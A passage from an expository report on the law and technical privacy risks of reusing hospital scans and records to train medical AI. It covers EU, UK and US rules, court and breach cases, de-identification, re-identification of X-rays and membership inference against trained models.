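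If the data are personal, a hospital or company that reuses them needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is one of six. A public hospital might rely on a task in the public interest, and a company on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the patients. Health data also need an exception under Article 9, which otherwise bans their use. Explicit consent is one exception and scientific research is another, but the research exception applies only where EU or national law provides for it.

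A transfer that is lawful in one member state may therefore be unlawful in another. In France, researchers who follow a standard method set by the data protection authority can reuse existing records without individual authorisation, but they must inform patients, who may object. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals use their own patients' data for research without consent, but generally stops them from passing personal data to others. A German hospital could train a model on its patients' coded scans but might not be allowed to send those scans to a company.

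The GDPR makes other allowances for research. Article 5 treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first collected the data, and Article 14 lets a recipient skip individual notices if sending them would take disproportionate effort. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, such as using no more data than necessary and removing identities where the research allows it. Patients can object to research use unless the work is necessary for a task in the public interest.

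It is less clear when product development counts as research. The GDPR's preamble includes technological development and privately funded research in the term, but its binding articles don't define it. A company that publishes its methods and tests them openly has a good claim to the exception, stronger than that of a company just tuning a product it already sells.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would define scientific research and state that it may serve a commercial interest. It would also write into the GDPR that data may be personal for one organisation and not for another, and confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. Each of these changes would help the company in the example of the coded scans. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to them before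 they become law.

### European Union: the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for genetic data and a few other categories follow in 2031. The GDPR will still apply, but the regulation adds a common procedure in which a developer applies to a public authority instead of negotiating with each hospital.

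Every member state must set up a health data access body. A developer applies to this body, explaining its purpose and the data it needs. The body checks the purpose against a list of permitted uses, which includes training and testing algorithms for medical devices, and a list of prohibited uses, which includes advertising and decisions about a person's job or insurance. If the application succeeds, the body issues a permit for up to ten years. Hospitals must then supply the data, which is a large change from the GDPR, under which they may share data for research but usually don't have to.

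The developer works on the patients' data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that records what users do, and never receives its own copy. It may take out only results that contain no personal data. The data inside will be anonymous if that is enough for the purpose and pseudonymous if it isn't. The developer will want to take out its trained model, but whether a model can contain personal data is a difficult question.

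Patients may opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and may later reverse that choice. An opt-out does not affect permits already issued. Member states may override opt-outs for some work by public bodies, such as protecting public health. Access bodies publish information about permits instead of writing to patients about each project. Patients who never look at that information will be in much the same position as the Dutch patients who did not know about their hospital's opt-out.

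### United Kingdom: confidentiality, its exemption and the opt-out

British hospitals must comply with both data protection law and a duty of confidentiality to patients, which judges developed through court cases. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 states that scientific research can be commercial. A transfer of patient data may be lawful under data protection law and still breach confidentiality.

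A hospital can share a patient's records with others who treat that patient because it can assume the patient agrees. This implied consent does not cover training a company's software, which needs explicit consent, a legal requirement, a strong public interest or a statutory exemption. In England and Wales, the exemption comes from section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. The Health Research Authority decides on research applications, with advice from the independent Confidentiality Advisory Group. Applicants must show that the use has a medical purpose in the public interest, and that neither obtaining consent nor using anonymous data is practicable. Approval lifts only the duty of confidentiality, so the hospital must still comply with data protection law.

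Confidentiality does not protect anonymous data. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held, in a case brought by Source Informatics, that pharmacists would not breach confidence by selling the company prescription data without patients' names. The judges reasoned that the duty protects patients' privacy, which the scheme did not threaten, and does not give patients control over information about them. This reasoning does not help a person who objects to the reuse itself.

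England's national data opt-out, which started in 2018, stops the use of confidential patient information for research and planning, mainly where a project relies on section 251. It does not apply to anonymous data or to studies the patient has separately agreed to join. Someone who has opted out may therefore still have a scan in a company's training set if the hospital made it anonymous first, which some people who register probably do not expect.

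### One hospital and 100,000 scans

Suppose a company wants to use a hospital's 100,000 chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them to train a tool that it will sell, and no patient has given permission. The legal requirements depend on the country and on whether the law still treats the data as identifying patients.

| | Data that identify nobody | Data that still count as identifying | What patients can do |
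|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Removal of 18 identifiers or an expert's finding; no board or patient has to agree under HIPAA | A limited data set with a signed agreement, or a board waiver; payment may cover costs only | Nothing for de-identified data |
| EU, under the GDPR | Outside the GDPR if truly anonymous | Legal basis, a research exception in EU or national law, safeguards and usually notice | Object, with exceptions |
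| EU, from 2029 | Permit and secure environment | The same, if anonymous data will not do | Opt out of later permits |
| England | Outside confidentiality and data protection law if truly anonymous | Section 251 approval and a basis in data protection law | Use the national opt-out |

An American hospital would probably start with the data in the second column, but removing every identifying word from the reports is difficult. If the hospital's software missed such words as often as the Boston program did, about 360 would remain in the 100,000 reports. A hospital that knew this could not be sure of meeting a standard that requires removing all 18 identifiers. An expert could take the remaining words into account and might still find the risk of identifying patients very small.

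If the English hospital used section 251, it would have to remove patients who had opted out. At the official opt-out rate of 5.62 per cent, the company would receive about 94,400 of the 100,000 scans. The hospital could supply all of them if it made the data anonymous before sharing. Hospitals therefore have a reason to describe their data as anonymous whenever they plausibly can. Research in the NHS will usually also need the Health Research Authority's general approval.

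The EU system from 2029 differs most from the American one in how the data is controlled after a company gets access. In the United States, the company has a copy on its own servers, and the hospital depends on a contract to control it. In the EU, the company works inside a secure environment, and the access body can close its account. This seems the better protection, though it costs more and public bodies must build and maintain the secure environments.

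### Direct care and pandemic data

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust gave DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The trust relied on implied consent, although the project went well beyond the patients being treated. Streams used a fixed NHS formula rather than machine learning, but the case became the standard warning about hospitals sharing patient records with AI companies.

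The trust argued that the app served direct care. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken data protection law. Patients would not reasonably have expected the trust to use their records to test an app. The regulator made the finding against the trust, not DeepMind. It imposed no fine but required the trust to sign an undertaking and commission an audit.

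Andrew Prismall, a former patient, then sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. The claim failed because it treated everyone alike, while the records ranged from sensitive histories to trivial entries, and some patients could not have shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. Neither court held that the transfer had been proper.

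The Foresight project had better safeguards than the Royal Free but still faced objections over the purpose for which it used patient records. Researchers at University College London and King's College London were training a model to predict patients' future health from the records of some 57 million people in England. The records were de-identified and stayed inside a secure NHS environment, but those from family doctors came from a collection set up for Covid-19 research. In 2025 representatives of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that a general predictive model went beyond that purpose and that nobody had consulted them. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after a complaint. The pause was not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

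### Disputes about de-identified data

In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a former patient challenged a transfer of hospital records for AI research in the United States. The University of Chicago Medical Center had given Google records of adult patients treated between 2009 and 2016, with names removed but treatment dates and doctors' free-text notes left in. Because of the dates, the records could not have met the HIPAA standard that requires removing 18 types of identifier. Matt Dinerstein alleged in 2019 that Google could identify people by combining the records with its own data, such as phone locations. He also argued that the hospital had in effect sold the records, because it received a licence to use the resulting models.

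A district court dismissed the case in 2020, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2023. The appeals court held that Dinerstein lacked standing because he had not alleged that Google had tried to identify him or that he had suffered a concrete harm. It did not decide whether the transfer complied with HIPAA. HIPAA does not let patients sue over violations, so a patient like Dinerstein has to sue under other law.

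I-MED's transfers to Annalise.ai in Australia raised the same issue, and in that case a regulator did examine the de-identification. The Privacy Commissioner decided in I-MED's favour after preliminary inquiries. This was not a court ruling, and it concerned only one company's process, so it would not cover a hospital that removed identities less carefully.

### Staff who put records into AI tools

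Several recent cases involve staff who used AI tools without going through any legal route. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) describes a notice that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York published on 5 November 2026. The institution found that people it did not name had entered patient information into AI tools for radiology research, without patients' permission and against its privacy policies. It learned of the problem on 6 September and published the notice 60 days later, the longest delay that HIPAA allows.

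The information included medical record numbers, numbers that identify individual scans, dates and diagnoses, but no patient names or addresses. Medical record numbers are on both of HIPAA's lists of identifiers, so the data were neither de-identified nor a limited data set, and researchers would normally have needed authorisation or a board's waiver. Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. It said it had found no evidence that unauthorised people had accessed the information.

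Diaz (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* that Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore notified the patients and offered them credit monitoring after an employee put their data into an AI tool the hospital had not approved. The upload had no apparent connection with research. The file was a spreadsheet with names, treatment dates, record numbers and medications, according to a local news report, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). It contained no Social Security or financial account numbers, so credit monitoring does little about the information that leaked.

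The hospital told the employee to delete the conversation and asked the AI company to delete the data. There is no public evidence that the company trained a model on the data. The hospital has disclosed the breach, but the main uncertainty is what happened to the data after the upload.

Ethics review does not prevent accidental uploads of patient data to outside AI tools. Loma Linda University Health (2026), a Californian hospital group, reported that someone uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform by mistake in May 2026, during a study that its ethics board had approved. The file may have included dates of birth and medical record numbers. Hospitals can block AI tools, but only those they know about. Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, after finding that a physician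 had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026).

### The recordings at Dayton Children's Hospital

In November 2026, a mother suing as Jane Doe filed a federal lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The hospital uses Abridge, software that records conversations between clinicians and patients and drafts the notes. The mother alleges that the hospital recorded her children's visits without meaningful consent, according to WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026). Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (2026) adds the allegation that the recordings went to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products. The children's care included mental health services.

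These are allegations, and the hospital says it strongly disputes them. The mother wants the court to award damages and stop the hospital from using the software. Van Alstin writes that the case has received class-action status, while WHIO reports only that she filed it as a class action. WHIO's account is more likely to be correct so soon after filing, because a judge normally decides later whether one person can represent a whole group.

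The complaint makes two claims that a court could decide differently. Recording a visit to write the notes is part of the child's care, and HIPAA does not require a signature for that. Using the recording to improve a supplier's product mainly benefits the supplier and is harder to describe as the hospital's treatment or operations. Much may depend on whether Abridge removed identities first and whether its contract with the hospital allowed that.

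State law may matter more than HIPAA in such cases. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a separate suit claiming that health care providers' use of AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. A wiretapping claim concerns the act of recording, so a hospital could lose even if it handled the recordings afterwards as HIPAA requires.

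## Removing identities from images and records, and how it fails

Hospitals have good legal reasons to remove patients' identities from data before sharing it. Removing them works fairly well for tables of words and numbers. It is harder for images, because the anatomy a radiologist needs to see can also identify the patient.

### What hospitals remove

Direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and record numbers, identify a person on their own. Software deletes them or replaces each patient's number with a random code that keeps that patient's scans linked. Destroying the list that matches codes to patients doesn't necessarily make the data anonymous, because the rest of the file may still identify the patient.

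Dates and places identify people in combination. Someone who knows that a neighbour went into hospital on 3 March may need only that date and her age to find her record in a published table. Hospitals can reduce a date to its year, or shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount, as the Boston team did, and they can replace a town with a larger area. Under HIPAA's fixed list, a hospital may keep the first three digits of an American postcode if the area they cover has more than 20,000 residents, and must put everyone aged 90 or over into one group.

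Free text is harder to de-identify, since doctors can write anything in it. A radiologist might note that the patient fell at a named factory or is the sister of a nurse on the ward. A program may miss these identifying details, or it may delete medical terms that contain names, such as "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease". The system in *A Utility-preserving De-identification Pipeline for Cross-hospital Radiology Data Sharing* (2026) therefore uses one list of terms to remove and another of disease terms to keep.

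Medical images usually come in a format called DICOM, which attaches a header with details such as the patient's name, age, sex and date of birth in labelled fields. Radiologists rely on the header to know whose scan they are reading, as Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024) explain in *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*. Clearing the standard fields is simple, but scanner manufacturers add private fields, and the serial numbers that scanners give to images often contain a date and time. Deleting the whole header would remove the distance between pixels, which is needed to measure a tumour.

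Clearing the header does not remove text printed into the picture, which the Boston team had to black out. In 2017 Google and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to publish 100,000 chest X-rays, but the release fell through two days beforehand, after the NIH told Google that the images still contained personal information, according to Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*. The NIH did publish ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with black boxes over personal details in the images.

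Head scans record the surface of the face as well as the brain, and ordinary software can turn that surface into a portrait. A Mayo Clinic team led by the computer scientist Christopher Schwarz found that commercial face recognition software could identify people from brain MRI scans, according to Health Imaging's *Software accurately identifies patients using brain MRI scans, Mayo study finds*. In the team's 2019 experiment, the software matched photographs of 70 out of 84 volunteers to the right scan. Brain researchers rarely need the nose or cheeks, so they can delete the face before sharing a scan, but a surgeon studying sinuses can't.

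Photographs of eye disease are hard to anonymise because signs such as a drooping eyelid are part of the face. *ROFI* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes software that changes the patient's face but keeps the signs of eye disease, and that hid the identity in over 95 per cent of images. Doctors at a hospital in Wuhan picked out every patient with an eye disease from the altered photographs, but missed 15 per cent when the photographs were pixelated instead. The hospital can restore the original face with a key, which helps with later treatment, but the altered photographs remain pseudonymous while the key exists.

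### Deciding when enough has gone

HIPAA allows data to be de-identified either by removing a fixed list of 18 identifiers or by relying on an expert's judgement. Removing the listed identifiers is cheap, and a technician can do it without knowing any statistics, but the list is the same however unusual the patient is. A record that gives only a year, a state and an extremely rare disease contains none of the listed identifiers and may still describe a single person. HIPAA also bars a hospital from releasing data under this method if it actually knows the data could identify someone, but that rule covers only some of these cases.

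An expert can assess a dataset by considering who will receive it, what other information they could match it with, and how many patients share each combination of details. This can let a hospital keep exact dates if, for example, the recipient works in a tightly controlled system. HIPAA does not put a number on a "very small" risk, so two experts could disagree about the same dataset.

One way to measure the risk is k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002. In the 1990s she had found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in an insurance dataset without names by matching postcode, sex and date of birth with the public voter list. Statisticians call such details quasi-identifiers. A table is k-anonymous if at least k people share each combination of quasi-identifiers in it. Someone who knows those details about a patient then has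 at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right record.

In this invented example, every patient is unique before release. The hospital then groups ages into ten-year bands and shortens the postcodes, which raises k to 3.

| Age | Sex | Postcode | Age as released | Postcode as released | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | F | LS6 | 40–49 | LS | Fluid |
| 44 | F | LS8 | 40–49 | LS | Nothing abnormal |
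| 48 | F | LS11 | 40–49 | LS | Nodule |
| 62 | M | LS6 | 60–69 | LS | Tuberculosis |
| 63 | M | LS9 | 60–69 | LS | Tuberculosis |
| 69 | M | LS17 | 60–69 | LS | Tuberculosis |

The table protects the women fairly well. A colleague who knows that a 44-year-old woman from LS8 is in it can't tell which of three findings is hers without already knowing something that rules out the others. It doesn't protect the men, because anyone who knows that a 63-year-old man from LS9 is in it learns that he has tuberculosis.

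When a hospital decides which columns count as quasi-identifiers, it will normally choose age and postcode and leave out the scan. But if software can tell that two X-rays show the same person, the X-ray makes each patient's row unique, however wide the age bands are.

### How an X-ray identifies a patient

Packhäuser and colleagues tested whether software can tell if two chest X-rays come from the same patient. They used a Siamese network, which runs two images through identical copies of a network and compares the results. They trained it on 800,000 pairs of X-rays from ChestX-ray14, half from the same patient and half from different patients, and tested it on 100,000 pairs from other patients. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.994, meaning that, given one pair from the same patient and one pair from different patients, the network would score the same-patient pair higher 99.4 per cent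 of the time.

One version of the network recognised 97 per cent of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and still recognised 86 per cent of pairs taken 12 years apart. New diseases hardly affected the results. Maps of the areas that influenced the network most showed the ribs, collarbones, lungs and outline of the heart. The network also reached an AUC of 0.987 on X-rays from Stanford without further training.

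An attacker is more likely to have one X-ray and a large dataset to search. The network wrongly matched 1.8 per cent of the pairs from different patients, so at that rate, comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 in ChestX-ray14 would produce about 2,000 false matches.

Ranking the images by similarity works much better. The team trained another network to do this and tested it on a pool of 25,596 images, where the closest image showed the same patient 99.63 per cent of the time. The figure was 94.4 per cent for 6,454 Stanford X-rays and 88.2 per cent for 781 X-rays from a mixed Covid-19 collection. These figures depend on the patient having another image in the pool. A search for someone who isn't there will still return a closest image, and the attacker may not know that it is wrong.

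Macpherson, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Reidentification from Chest Radiographs*, trained a similar system on X-rays from six British hospitals. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Keyed Nonlinear Transform*, report that it ranked the right patient first 97.6 per cent of the time in a study of over a million X-rays. The search probably covered closer to 100,000 images, because the team tested the system on only 10 per cent of the patients, according to the data description in *UK Multi-hospital Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Dataset for Patient Reidentification (2006–2019)*. The team did not establish how strict the matching should be as the database grows, which anyone using the system to identify a stranger would need to know.

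The same technique has good uses. Ueda and colleagues developed their version to find CT scans filed under the wrong patient. Radiologists can also make such comparisons by eye. In *Screening Patient Misidentification Errors Using a Deep Learning Model of Chest Radiography* by Kim, Cho and colleagues, radiologists judged with an average accuracy of 90 per cent whether two chest X-rays showed the same person.

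An attacker can sometimes recover removed information without analysing anatomy, by finding another copy of the same image. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined two public copies of a brain tumour dataset that lacked patient codes. The study matched their images to the original release, which still had the codes, and recovered the codes for one part of the data. The codes don't lead to names, but removing them from one copy achieves little while another copy still has them.

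### Linking X-rays to written reports

A hospital may publish its X-rays and hold back the reports, which contain more detail. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested whether an attacker who already has the reports could work out which X-ray each one describes. They used public AI models that score how well a text fits an image. The attacker scores every report against each X-ray and keeps only the X-rays whose best report scores much higher than the second best.

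With the reports alone, the attacker could rarely match an X-ray to its report. Across eight models and three datasets, the right report came first for at most 0.40 per cent of X-rays. The attack became much stronger when the attacker also knew the sex, five-year age band and X-ray beam direction for every report, and could discard the reports that didn't fit. In a dataset from 70 institutions, this cut the candidates from 24,587 to a median of 327, and the attacker picked the right report for about 68 of the 100 X-rays with the widest margins. With the same details but no AI model, the attacker got about 25 right. Adding the year of the X-ray cut the median to 24 candidates, and 99 of the 100 matches were right.

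These results favour the attacker in several ways. The 100 X-rays were only about 0.4 per cent of those tested. When the pool grew to all 123,100 studies in the dataset, success fell from 68 to 37 per cent. Errors in 5 per cent of each type of detail reduced success to 41 per cent. The margin also did not show whether the right report was in the collection at all. A successful attacker learns which X-ray belongs to which report, but learns names only if the reports include them.

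The study also exposed a weakness in date shifting. The Boston team scattered its patients' dates across a century, so few patients share a shifted year. If the X-rays and the reports both show that year, it works almost like a patient number. Among the Boston X-rays that the attack selected, a random guess from the reports with matching details would have been right about 41 per cent of the time.

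Six ways of rewording or shortening the reports left the attack about as successful as before. Reducing each report to a list of 14 findings cut success on the 1,000 clearest cases from 28.7 to 2.0 per cent, but it also removed every mention of severity, measurements and which side of the body was affected. A hospital would do better to publish fewer details beside the images, and it can run this attack on its own data before deciding which details to keep.

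### MirrorNet

Simkó (2026) claims in *MIRRORNET* that a de-identified scan "is, in effect, a photograph of the patient". MirrorNet is a pair of neural networks that turn a slice of a pelvic CT scan into a picture of a face, and a face into a slice. Simkó reports that it recovers a recognisable likeness of the patient from the scan alone.

Simkó's experiment can't show that a network can recover a patient's face from a scan. No photographs exist of the 180 patients whose scans he used, so he paired each scan with a photograph of an unrelated man from a public collection. The networks therefore had no real link between a patient's body and face to learn, and Simkó could compare the face they generated for a new scan only with a stranger's.

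Simkó lists sex among the characteristics that the network recovered, although every photograph showed a man. The average pixel error was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the paper does not report the error for a single average face. It also does not test whether a patient could be picked out of a pool of candidates. Researchers would need scans and photographs of the same people, as Schwarz's team had for brain scans, to find out whether a pelvic scan can reveal a face.

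### What a real attack would need

To find a named person in an X-ray dataset, an attacker must already have an X-ray known to be of that person. Packhäuser and colleagues suggest it could come from a stolen CD, a clinic's mistake or a data breach. The attacker also needs a trained matching network, which is no longer a serious obstacle, and the person must be in the dataset. For controlled datasets such as Boston's, the attacker also has to get past the access conditions or break the agreement not to re-identify anyone.

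The attacker's gain depends on the information published with the images. ChestX-ray14 lists age, sex and up to 14 findings for each X-ray, so a match could reveal an illness the attacker did not know about. Someone who stole a hospital's whole archive would probably learn more from the stolen records than from any match. The attack makes more sense for someone with a single image, such as a former partner who has it on an old CD.

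Packhäuser and colleagues also describe an attack in which the attacker starts without knowing the patient's name. If the same patient appears in several datasets that each hold different details, the attacker can match the images and combine the details until they identify one person. This attack is harder for hospitals to prevent because it doesn't require a leaked, labelled X-ray. It is unclear how often patients appear in more than one public dataset.

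### Altering the image

Hospitals could also change the image itself, but it is difficult to remove the identity without removing the disease. In *Semantics versus Identity*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods at the same level of protection. They adjusted each one until an attacker's closest match was right only 20 per cent of the time, then measured how well diagnostic software worked on the altered images. Their own method masks the areas that a re-identification network relies on, then uses an image generator to fill the gaps based on medical features taken from the original.

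| Task, at 20 per cent attack success | Original images | Blurring | Masking and regenerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings, Chest-XRay (AUC) | 0.848 | 0.643 | 0.750 |
| Chest X-ray findings, CheXpert (AUC) | 0.872 | 0.807 | 0.863 |
| Chest X-ray findings, Boston (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.672 | 0.744 |
| Eye disease in retina photographs, EyePACS (AUC) | 0.815 | 0.496 | 0.696 |
| Outlining structures in retina photographs, Refuge2 (overlap with experts, 0 to 1) | 0.901 | 0.341 | 0.620 |

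The new method beat blurring on every task, but its performance loss ranged from almost nothing on CheXpert to nearly a third of the overlap score on Refuge2, so a hospital would have to test it on its own task before relying on it. An attacker who is right one time in five is still a real threat, and reducing that rate to one in ten lowered accuracy further on every task.

The results also depend on how strong an attacker the researchers assume. Lee and Kim scrambled the numerical features that a hospital sends to a cloud service in place of the image. Scrambling cut the re-identification AUC from 0.635 to 0.586 and lowered the diagnostic AUC by only 0.01. But even the AUC of 0.635 before scrambling is far below the 0.994 that Packhäuser and colleagues achieved, because Lee and Kim assumed an attacker who had not trained a network to recognise patients. They also describe an earlier defence,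 PriCheXy-Net, which warps the X-ray and cut the re-identification AUC from 0.818 to 0.577.

A determined attacker would train a new network on the altered images. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, test their defence against attackers who do this. Their method tries to gather the identifying information into one small part of the image's internal representation, then swaps that part for another patient's. They also train diagnostic software on the altered images and test it on real ones, which is closer to what a developer would do.

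Another approach is to release synthetic images instead of real ones. The 2026 pipeline that filters reports with term lists also does this, and diagnostic models trained on its output performed about as well as models trained on the originals. It is less certain that synthetic images protect the original patients. In a 2026 competition, a test linked synthetic images to training patients at close to the maximum rate for every entry whose images looked anatomically plausible. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (2026) questions whether this shows a real leak, since a good generator trained on few patients will produce images that resemble theirs. The one entry that scored well for privacy produced poor images. Like other trained models, the generator can also leak information about its training data.

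### Whether scans are biometric data

Packhäuser and colleagues conclude that deep learning can use a chest X-ray like a fingerprint, and that public X-ray datasets are therefore not entirely anonymous. Simkó argues that regulators should treat scans as biometric data, like fingerprints and photographs. His experiment gives little support for this, but the chest X-ray studies do support it. Patients can't change the anatomy that identifies them, and nobody can recall a dataset after thousands of people have downloaded it. Matching software also improves, so an image that was safe to publish in 2015 may not be safe now.

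HIPAA's list of identifiers includes biometric identifiers and any other unique identifying characteristic. If scans were classified as biometric identifiers, then on a strict reading a hospital could not remove everything on the list while leaving a chest X-ray in the data. A limited data set must leave out biometric identifiers too, so the hospital would need an expert's finding, patients' authorisation or a board's waiver. In Europe, health data already have special protection, so the main effect would be on when a hospital may call a scan anonymous.

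The main counterargument is that re-identification rarely happens outside experiments. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, tested whether radiologists would recognise patients in a research dataset, which ethics committees often worry about. Radiologists read ten chest X-rays, and at least a day later they saw twelve more, half of them from patients they had seen before. They said they remembered half of the repeat patients, but also a fifth of the new ones. They correctly recalled a patient's invented name or place in the sequence in only 5 of 396 cases. This is good evidence that accidental recognition is a small risk, but the study did not test deliberate matching.

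In the best-known re-identifications of health data, such as Sweeney's discovery of Weld's record, researchers identified people in tables of data to show that it could be done. In 2016 the Australian government published billing records for about 2.9 million people. It withdrew them after researchers at the University of Melbourne showed that they could decode the numbers identifying doctors. The researchers later showed that they could also identify patients, including public figures, from known facts such as the dates of operations and births.

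A 2011 review led by Khaled El Emam, a specialist in health data privacy, found 14 re-identification attacks, which on average identified about a quarter of the records. Only one targeted health data that met a recognised de-identification standard, and it identified 0.013 per cent of the records. That is reassuring about carefully prepared tables, but the review predates the software that matches X-rays.

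The small number of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a blackmailer or an insurer would have no reason to announce a match, and the patient might never find out how the information leaked. *Global healthcare fairness* argues for sharing more data, because varied public datasets make prediction models more accurate for more people. Together, these points favour controlled access over either open publication or no sharing. Researchers still use the data widely under Boston's system, which gives the hospital some idea of who holds a copy. Publishing fewer details with each image also helps, even for images with no recognisable anatomy, such as photographs of embryos.

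## What a trained model can reveal, and the methods that limit it

A company that trains a tool on hospital scans sells the trained model but keeps the scans. The sale can still put patients' privacy at risk. Besides general knowledge, such as how fluid around a lung looks on an X-ray, the model can retain details of particular patients, and people who use it can sometimes extract those details.

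### How traces of patients stay in a model

When a condition is common, the parameter changes that reduce a model's error on one patient's X-ray during training also reduce it on thousands of others, so no single X-ray has much effect on the model. An X-ray of a rare deformity has few others like it, so training can reduce the error on it only by fitting the parameters to that image. This is memorisation, which means that a model's output for a record depends on whether that record was in the training data. Vitaly Feldman's theoretical work suggests that a model must memorise some unusual examples to do as well as possible on new patients, since some of those patients will be unusual too.

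An attacker can use what a model has memorised to find out whether a person was in the training data, or to make an image generator reproduce a training image. When several hospitals train a model together, someone who sees the messages between them may be able to reconstruct a patient's image. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) proposes judging such leaks by how much the attacker must already know about the patient and how sensitive the leaked information is.

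### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was used to train a model. Suppose an attacker has a chest X-ray of a woman who had pneumonia. The attacker enters it into a diagnostic tool, which gives a 91 per cent chance of pneumonia. To estimate what the tool would have answered without her X-ray in its training data, the attacker trains similar models, some with the X-ray and some without. If the models trained with it usually answer about 90 per cent and the others about 70 per cent, the tool was probably trained on it too.

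Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how exposed individual patients are to this attack. They used seven clinical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, heart recordings and emergency department records. For each one they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had seen any given record and 100 had not. The attack's AUC on that record is

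AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence in the right answer among models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same figures for models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the record made no difference, the AUC is 0.5. If the two groups have the same spread, an AUC of 0.95 means their averages are about 2.3 standard deviations apart.

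Across all records combined, the attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset they worked almost perfectly on a few patients. Larger models exposed more people. For the skin photographs, the share of patients on whom the attacks reached an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero with a small model to one in ten with a much larger one, which was also better at diagnosis.

These figures are for a strong attacker who has the patient's exact record and can train many comparison models on similar data. Some patients in the emergency records remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The team also attacked two public chest X-ray models, one trained on Stanford's images and one on Boston's, using a single ready-made model for comparison. This attack needed no special hardware and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65.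 But all the non-members came from the other hospital, so the attack may have partly detected differences between the hospitals.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that a developer can leak much more than necessary about who was in the training data without gaining any accuracy. They passed X-rays from Stanford through ready-made networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, then trained small classifiers on those numbers. With one network, the simplest classifier had a diagnostic AUC of 0.772 and a membership AUC, which measures how well an attacker can tell whether a patient was in the training data, of 0.694. A larger classifier raised the membership AUC to 0.907, while the diagnostic AUC was 0.766. The share of patients with a membership AUC of at least 0.9 rose from 1.4 to 59.6 per cent. That network had already been trained on Stanford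 images, but the same pattern appeared, less strongly, on the public ChestX-ray14 dataset.

How sure an attacker can be also depends on how likely the person was to be in the training data in the first place. The attack on the leakiest classifier caught 12.4 per cent of members at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of non-members. At that setting, a flag would be right about 99 per cent of the time if half the people tested were in the data, but only about 11 per cent of the time if one in 1,000 were.

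*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference attacks are seldom certain enough to be a real threat, and that developers may sacrifice accuracy to prevent them for little benefit. That is a fair objection for a general chest X-ray model, where a successful attack reveals only that someone once had an X-ray at a certain hospital. It is much weaker for a model trained on people with one disease. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work, where everyone in the training data has cancer.

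### Which patients are most exposed

Patients from small groups are often more exposed than others. Knolle and colleagues compared the most exposed 1 per cent of the emergency records with the whole dataset. Records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126 per cent more common in the exposed group, those of Black patients 31 per cent and those of cancer patients 18 per cent. In the mammograms, findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed records, although the models had been trained only to judge breast density.

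Askari and Golnari found that patients whose X-rays were unlike the others were more exposed. This probably explains much of the risk to small groups, since their records have fewer close neighbours in the dataset. The model's ability to detect race or sex does not seem to cause the exposure. How strongly the model's numerical representation of an X-ray reflected these characteristics barely predicted the patient's exposure. Removing most of that information left the leakage unchanged, though it narrowed the gaps between age groups in missed disease.

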